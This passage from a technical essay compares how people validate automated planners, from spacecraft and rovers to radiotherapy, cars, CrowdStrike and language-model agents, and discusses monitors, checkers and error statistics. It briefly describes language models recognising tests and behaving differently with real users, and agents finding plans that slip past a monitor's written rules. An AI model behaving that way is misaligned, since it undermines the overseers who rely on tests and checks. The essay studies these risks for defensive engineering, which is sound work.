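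The model itself may change, and results from one version may not apply to the next. Kekatos and colleagues note that armed forces buy models as finished components, which suppliers update on their own schedules, and so prefer to control the connection between the agent and its tools. A company that rents a model over the internet is in much the same position. In SOTERIA's airline test, the four models had the same tools and policy, but their conformance rates without a safeguard ranged from 58% to 82%.

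The instructions and tools are also part of what the company has tested. Adding a sentence to the instructions can change the same model's choices. A new tool can give an agent another way to do something the rules forbid, as the record-copying tools did in the evacuation example.

Even an unchanged agent may produce different results when a test is repeated. He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the same 50 airline tasks, with no safeguard and with the setting that makes its choice of words least random. The number of violations still varied, with a mean of 31 per run and a standard deviation of about four. Some of the variation may have come from the simulated customers, also played by the same model, but real customers vary too. One success on a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed at it again, so testers need to repeat tasks as well as collect different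 ones.

Results also carry over poorly to unfamiliar tasks. Without a safeguard, Gemini 3 Flash broke no rules in 90% of the shop tasks, but in only 58% of the airline tasks and 51% of the file and document tasks. A company that had tested it only in the shop would have overestimated its reliability elsewhere. Engineers can limit a scheduler's operating range by restricting the number and kinds of activities. An agent that accepts requests in ordinary language has no such clear boundary, and one customer's message may combine several tasks that the company tested only separately.

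Finally, research in 2025 and 2026 found that language models can sometimes recognise a test, and that this can affect how they behave. Invented customers and unusually tidy databases may reveal a test. If the model can tell sample tasks from real ones, a clean record may be weak evidence of how it will behave with real customers. More realistic tests help, but testers can't be sure that they have removed every clue.

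A monitor outside the model avoids part of this problem, because it blocks a forbidden call whether or not the model has recognised a test. But it protects only against what its rules cover. If a model behaves well in tests and worse with customers, the company may not discover that a rule is missing until the agent has done something the rules should have forbidden.

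## Which rungs can be shortened, automated or moved to the planner

In all six cases, at least some plans did not go through the whole testing ladder. People validated some things once and checked others for each plan, depending partly on how much time they had. Perseverance has two rows in the table because people came to trust its two planners in different ways.

| Case | Time between plan and execution | What people validated once | What they checked for each plan | Fallback | Known failure or gap |
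|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | None for a review | The planner, with 269 workstation tests per software release | Nothing | Idle and request a new plan | No measure of coverage |
| Perseverance's scheduler | Too short for a review on Earth | The planner, in 32 groups of tests and three trials on Mars | The list of activities, but not each schedule | Fault protection, then the old fixed-time system | The simulator shares code with the planner |
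| Claude's routes for Perseverance | Hours | The rover's hazard avoidance, but apparently not Claude | The whole route, by simulation and human review | Stay parked | Soft ground can look firm |
| Adaptive radiotherapy | Minutes | Whole sessions, on phantoms | The dose, with a second program, and the outlines, by eye | The original plan, or no treatment that day | Both programs use the same scan |
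| Automated cars | About 50 milliseconds | The checker, by proof and test drives | The next part of the trajectory and an emergency manoeuvre | The stored manoeuvre | Road users that the sensors miss |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No deliberate delay | The sensor software | The content file, with an automatic validator | None that worked without repairs by hand | The validator used a wrong definition |
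| Language-model agents (SOTERIA) | Seconds | Rules, tool contracts and sub-plans | The plan, by proof, and each tool call, with a monitor | Block the call and try another way | Wrong or missing rules |

Checks with short deadlines were not always weak. The car's check is the strictest in the table because it answers only one question, whether the car could cause a collision. CrowdStrike could have spent a few minutes testing each file, but it relied on a validator that never ran the files.

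### Software simulation

Simulation is the easiest rung to automate, but automating it saves less work than one might expect. Smith and colleagues spent less than 2% of their effort running the Deep Space 1 planner's tests. Most of the rest went into updating test cases, judging results and dealing with bugs.

Three of the teams shortened the rung by replacing many sampled runs with a calculation. The car's checker calculates every position that other road users could legally reach, instead of simulating thousands of drivers. SOTERIA proves that a plan obeys the rules for every booking that fits the tool contracts. Deep Space 1's engineers reduced 172,800 possible start times to 88 test cases by working out when the plan's structure would change. However, such calculations cover only what is in the model.

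Checking a whole plan can also reveal omissions, which a monitor may detect too late. One of SOTERIA's rules for file tasks requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a forbidden call, but it can't make the agent carry out a later step. He et al. therefore check beforehand that every path through the plan that finishes successfully includes reading the file back.

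Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 methods of judging what robots do. They found that methods generally provide less information about whether the robot did its task if they need fewer resources, produce results earlier or can be used more often. Among the methods that need the fewest resources are scores taken from the robot's own model. These may measure only how familiar an action looks, in which case a familiar-looking failure can score well. Formal checks can be quick and trustworthy, but only if their rules, measurements and physical assumptions fit the task.

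### Hardware tests

The cases differ most in hardware testing. JPL moved it to the planner, running Perseverance's scheduler on real rover computers and a nearly identical rover on Earth. Hospitals test whole adaptive sessions on phantoms but measure only some of the adapted plans after treatment, so rare faults can stay hidden for months.

CrowdStrike dropped the hardware test for each new rule, although the test was unusually practical. A spare computer was easy to obtain, the test would have taken minutes, and a crash is easy to recognise. Few other plans meet all three conditions. A hospital has the real machine but no substitute for the patient, and a spare rover on Earth would drive on different sand.

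### Shadow mode

Nobody can run a one-off plan in shadow mode and still use it on time, so shadow testing moves entirely to the planner or the checker. JPL replayed plans from Perseverance's first 600 Martian days, and Pek and Althoff ran their checker on recordings of a human driver near Munich.

Such records are hard to judge when the checker's actions change what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain this problem for a monitor that can make a car brake. If the monitor lets the car continue, later data show whether that was safe. If it brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. To find out which, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, including how other drivers would have reacted. This problem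 doesn't arise in pure shadow mode, because the monitor never intervenes.

### Limited live use

JPL kept this rung for Perseverance's scheduler, running three short trials and then limiting the scheduler's freedom for several months. The Deep Space 1 team lost its 12-hour trial to an unrelated fault and went straight to the two-day experiment. CrowdStrike now tests each content file on a few of its many computers first, which exposes the first users to any fault.

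Limited live use of a planner works best when it expands gradually. Salako and Muhammad cite a method by Bishop and colleagues for automated cars, in which engineers tie each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction of failure-free driving over a limited future period. The prediction improves as the cars accumulate safe driving. An airline could similarly let an assistant handle a few refunds before thousands, though the airline would have to treat a new version of the model as a new planner.

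### What 300 good plans show

To move the ladder to the planner, testers have to judge a sample of its plans. If none of 300 sample plans is bad, then by the 3/n rule the upper bound on the rate of bad plans is about 1%. With one bad plan in the sample, the bound would be about 1.6%. Engineers would normally correct the fault that produced the bad plan, but this would create a new version of the planner, and strictly speaking the old sample would not apply to it.

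The sample must also contain the same mix of tasks as live use. Suppose that 270 of the sample tasks are easy and 30 are hard. With no failures, the bound for hard tasks alone is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

If half of all live tasks are hard, failures on hard tasks alone could make almost 5% of all plans bad, despite the clean record.

Tests designed to find bugs deliberately don't match how often each situation occurs in ordinary use. Deep Space 1's all-pairs tests covered strange combinations as thoroughly as common ones. This is a good way to find faults, but passing such tests doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. A team that wants to find faults and also estimate that rate needs two sets of tests.

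Samples also provide less information if their results are correlated. Suppose the 300 plans come from 30 tasks with ten variations each, with a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same task. A common approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The 300 plans are then equivalent to about 107 independent results, and the bound rises to 2.8%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies a related problem, in which a program's chance of failing can depend on whether its last run failed.

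Deep Space 1 shows that a large number of test runs can be misleading. The reporter John McHale quotes Nicola Muscettola, a member of the team, as saying they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without encountering the deadlock that later stopped it in space. If those runs were representative, they would give an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 runs, yet the deadlock appeared on the second day of the experiment in space. Either the team was very unlucky or, more likely, the runs on Earth did not represent conditions on the spacecraft. The deadlock depended on precise timing, and many of the 3,000 runs may never have used the code that failed.

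### Adding other evidence

Clean runs are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may also have reviewed the design or used an earlier planner of the same kind. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence, but it normally requires a starting belief about every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then uses the complete set of starting beliefs that fits those statements and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

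Suppose engineers are prepared to say only that there is a 50% chance that the planner makes at most one bad plan in 1,000. They want to know how confident they can be, after 300 good plans, that the rate is no higher than 1%. In the worst case that fits their belief, the rate is either exactly 0.1% or just above 1%, with equal probability. Their confidence is then

0.5 × 0.999³⁰⁰ ÷ (0.5 × 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.5 × 0.99³⁰⁰) ≈ 94%.

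The same 300 plans would raise an initial confidence of 10% in the planner to 63%, and an initial confidence of 90% to over 99%. These results therefore justify much more trust in a small scheduler that engineers have analysed line by line than in a language model whose workings they don't understand.

This method also needs a stable mix of tasks and a fixed software version. Salako and Muhammad say successive runs are at best approximately independent. They also found that a log can support dangerously optimistic claims if it records that a checker failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Using such a log cautiously doesn't always solve the problem.

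### Setting a checker's limit from known failures

Conformal prediction uses examples with known outcomes to attach a guarantee to a program's scores. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies it to a robot that must avoid spilling. Before each short series of movements, a learned model predicts the chance of a spill. If the prediction exceeds a limit, a fallback controller takes over.

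To set the limit, the researchers collect movements that caused spills and look at the model's predictions for them. They choose a limit low enough to have stopped nearly all of these movements. If future spills come from the same distribution as the collected ones, the chance that the robot accepts a movement that will cause a spill is at most α, which the researchers choose in advance.

This α is the checker's miss rate, so the method supplies a number that most of the cases lack. But the method needs at least 1/α − 1 bad examples, or nine for a miss rate of 10% and 99 for 1%, and a good planner produces few bad plans. The two main radiotherapy studies measured 178 adapted plans between them and found no failures, so they couldn't have set such a limit. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a checker that rejected every plan would satisfy it.

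*CoFineLLM* (2025) uses conformal prediction with a language model that plans for a robot. The planner gives a set of possible actions for each step instead of a single one. Calibration uses sample tasks with known correct plans and scores each task by the planner's worst error at any step. The guarantee therefore covers the whole plan, with a chosen probability that every set contains the correct action. If a set contains several actions, someone or something still has to choose between them.

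These guarantees hold on average over many tasks, and only under the conditions in which the researchers collected the examples. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees fail once conditions change. They propose representing the surroundings with a generative model and allowing for some mismatch between that model and reality, and they demonstrate this in a simulator. Changing the planner can cause the same problem. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a guarantee may become invalid when engineers update the safety margins, since new margins can change how the robots behave.

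### Combining simulated and real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to shorten the hardware rung when testing learned robot policies, the programs that turn camera images into movements. Testers run a policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a small random selection of them with a real robot. The average difference between the real and simulated scores in the repeated scenes shows how far off the simulator is. If the policy scores 80 out of 100 across all the simulated scenes, but averages five points lower on the real robot than in simulation in the repeated scenes, the corrected estimate is 75.

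The researchers tested the method on robots that pick up toy kitchen items and other objects. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulations to 60 paired trials narrowed the confidence interval from 18.7 points to 16 and reduced the number of real trials needed for that precision by over 25%. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%. When they tested the second policy from different starting positions, the correlation was close to zero, and no number of simulations helped.

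An interval 16 points wide is useful for comparing two robots, but it is too wide to distinguish a planner that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 5%. The method also estimates average performance, not the chance of rare and serious failures. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same statistical approach with simulated scenes made by 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique for reconstructing scenes from images. Better reconstruction may improve the correlation, but the method still requires real trials in a random sample of scenes.

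### When the checker shares the planner's mistakes

Suppose 1% of a planner's plans are bad, and a checker catches 90% of bad plans. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the planner's errors, 0.1% of all plans are bad and get through. Now suppose half the bad plans come from a common-cause error that the checker always misses, while it still catches 90% of the rest. The share that gets through is

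0.5% + 10% × 0.5% = 0.55%.

That is 5.5 bad plans in every 1,000 instead of one. A better checker barely helps, as the last row of this table shows.

| Share of bad plans due to a common cause | Bad plans per 1,000 that get through if the checker catches 90% of the others | If it catches 99% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.05 |

In the 50% example, the checker rated at 90% catches only 45% of the planner's bad plans. Testers could easily miss this if they measured the checker by planting errors in good plans, because they would tend to plant errors they already knew about. They need to measure it on mistakes the planner made itself, and to find those mistakes without using the checker.

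Nobody seems to have measured the common-cause share for planners and their checkers, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among language models choosing the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small models with two kinds of instructions each, provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which implies that when one was wrong, another was wrong too about 60% of the time. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a plan, but the 60% figure suggests that the example's 50% is plausible.

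Buying the checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their errors become more similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. A larger panel doesn't solve the problem either, because averaging can cancel errors that individual judges make but not errors they all share (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

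Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by combining leading models with small ones, whose errors had little in common. But that panel of 11 was right slightly less often by majority vote than the three leading models (91.5% compared with 93.3%), so adding independent judges helps little if they are often wrong.

### Why a simple checker is easier to trust

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that the probability of two complex programs both failing is not simply the product of their failure rates, because some cases are difficult for both.

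They show that multiplication does work if the second program is simple enough that it might never fail at all. Applied to a planner and a checker, the argument has three steps:

1. A bad plan gets through only if the planner makes one and the checker misses it.
2. A perfect checker never misses, so this can happen only if the checker is imperfect.
3. Whether the checker is perfect does not depend on today's task. The chance of a bad plan getting through is therefore at most the planner's rate of bad plans multiplied by the probability that the checker is imperfect.

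If 1% of plans are bad and there is a 5% chance that the checker is imperfect, the bound is 0.05%, or one plan in 2,000. This figure averages a 95% chance that no bad plan ever gets through and a 5% chance that as many as one plan in 100 does. Littlewood and Rushby add that an assessor's doubts about the two programs may be related, for instance if one team wrote the requirements for both.

The original example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed it was free of faults. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. Among the cases here, the car's collision check and SOTERIA's monitor come closest to the simpler system. A second language model is far too complex for anyone to claim it might be perfect.

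A simple checker can still be wrong because of its inputs or its rules. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled faulty sensor data, and warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts are independent. He et al. corrected wrong rules and added missing ones in SOTERIA while auditing their results, so the checker was not perfect when they started.

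A planner that can retry is also more likely to get a bad plan past the checker. Suppose that every plan it can find for some task is bad, and that the checker has a 10% chance of missing each one. After a first attempt and eight retries, the chance that a bad plan has got through is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Wan and colleagues similarly distinguish judging ordinary candidates, where rare errors average out, from judging candidates produced by a system that searches for high scores. In the second case, a single kind of bad plan that the checker scores highly can be enough to make the checker useless. SOTERIA also lets a model retry, but a proof does not fail at random. The risk is instead that the model finds a plan that satisfies the written rules and breaks an unwritten one.

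### Whether a planner is just another controller

The best argument for planner validation is that it changes only what counts as a run. Instead of a journey, as for a cruise control, a run is a task for which the planner produces a plan that somebody then judges. The planner is a fixed program between updates, so a random sample of tasks supports the same statistics as a random sample of journeys. This argument is correct, and the record of Perseverance's scheduler suggests that planner validation also works in practice.

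However, it restores less than engineers had with the cruise control. A braking test at one speed also covers lower speeds, but a good plan for ten activities doesn't guarantee a good plan for nine. Somebody also has to recognise the bad plans in the sample. If testers use the live checker to judge the sample, a common-cause error will stay hidden both in the test and in live use. All 300 plans could pass, but the 1% bound would apply only to errors the checker can detect.

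Testers can draw a random sample of the requests a planner receives without listing every possible task. An airline could pick 300 of last month's requests at random and have people judge the plans. The result would bound the rate of bad plans for last month even if no two requests were alike. This responds to the strongest objection, which is that a planner that accepts any request has no stable operating range to validate. Ladkin and Littlewood's example of an operating system whose inputs never repeat seems to support that objection.

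Next month's requests may differ from those sampled. A strike may bring thousands of requests that hardly occurred before, and a dishonest customer who finds a wording that produces an undeserved refund will use it again. We can learn almost nothing from a random sample of ordinary requests about how the planner handles requests designed to make it fail. The objection is therefore too strong for ordinary customers over a short period, but right about hostile ones. Even a perfectly random sample can mislead if the language model recognises that it is being tested.

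### The conditions that separate the cases

A **bounded plan language** limits what a plan can contain. Perseverance's scheduler arranges at most 100 activities that people have defined, and a radiotherapy plan consists of machine settings. An airline can limit which tools an agent uses and how it combines them, though not what customers write. SOTERIA needed 24 rules for airline bookings and 41 for tasks with files, documents and command lines. Ready-made sub-plans narrowed the language further, and the share of plans that passed verification on the first attempt rose from 23% to 49%.

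A **stable planner** lets old evidence count for new plans. For this reason, Deep Space 1's managers refused late changes to the code but accepted new goals. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying evidence from one software version to the next, including one that assumes the change was an improvement. That assumption is risky for a language model, since a new version can be better on average but worse at one important task. Automated cars can manage without a stable planner if their checker and fallback are good enough.

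An independent checker needs its own source of information as well as its own code. The engineers who corrected Claude's route had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. Mobius3D had its own method of calculating the dose, but it used the same faulty scan as the planner. CrowdStrike's validator used the same wrong definition as the screen where engineers wrote the rules.

The **simulator must be accurate about the harm in question**, and general realism doesn't guarantee that. JPL's digital twin covered over 500,000 variables but may still have been wrong about soft sand. Testers also have to measure a checker's accuracy on the kind of input it will receive. Wan and colleagues describe a program that judges robots from video, and its accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded videos and videos from a learned simulator. SOTERIA handles one version of this problem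 during execution by stopping if a tool returns a result that its contract rules out, because the proof relied on that contract.

An **available fallback** makes it safe to reject a plan. The Deep Space 1 spacecraft could idle, and a hospital can postpone a treatment. A car can lose its fallback within a second, so its checker has to secure the next emergency manoeuvre before the car moves on. An airline assistant can refuse to start a task, but if it cancels a flight, fails to book another and then refuses to continue, the customer may be left without a seat. If a checker rejects almost a third of good plans, as one radiotherapy program did, the fallback will be used routinely and needs as much testing as the planner.

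These conditions can partly replace one another. Deep Space 1 had no checker in flight, but it had a stable planner, a limited set of goals and a spacecraft that could wait. A car's planner can be new and untested if the checker, its model of traffic and the emergency manoeuvre are sound. In July 2024 CrowdStrike had a bounded language for its rules and a stable program to read them, but it had no independent checker, no test run that could have revealed the crash and no automatic fallback.
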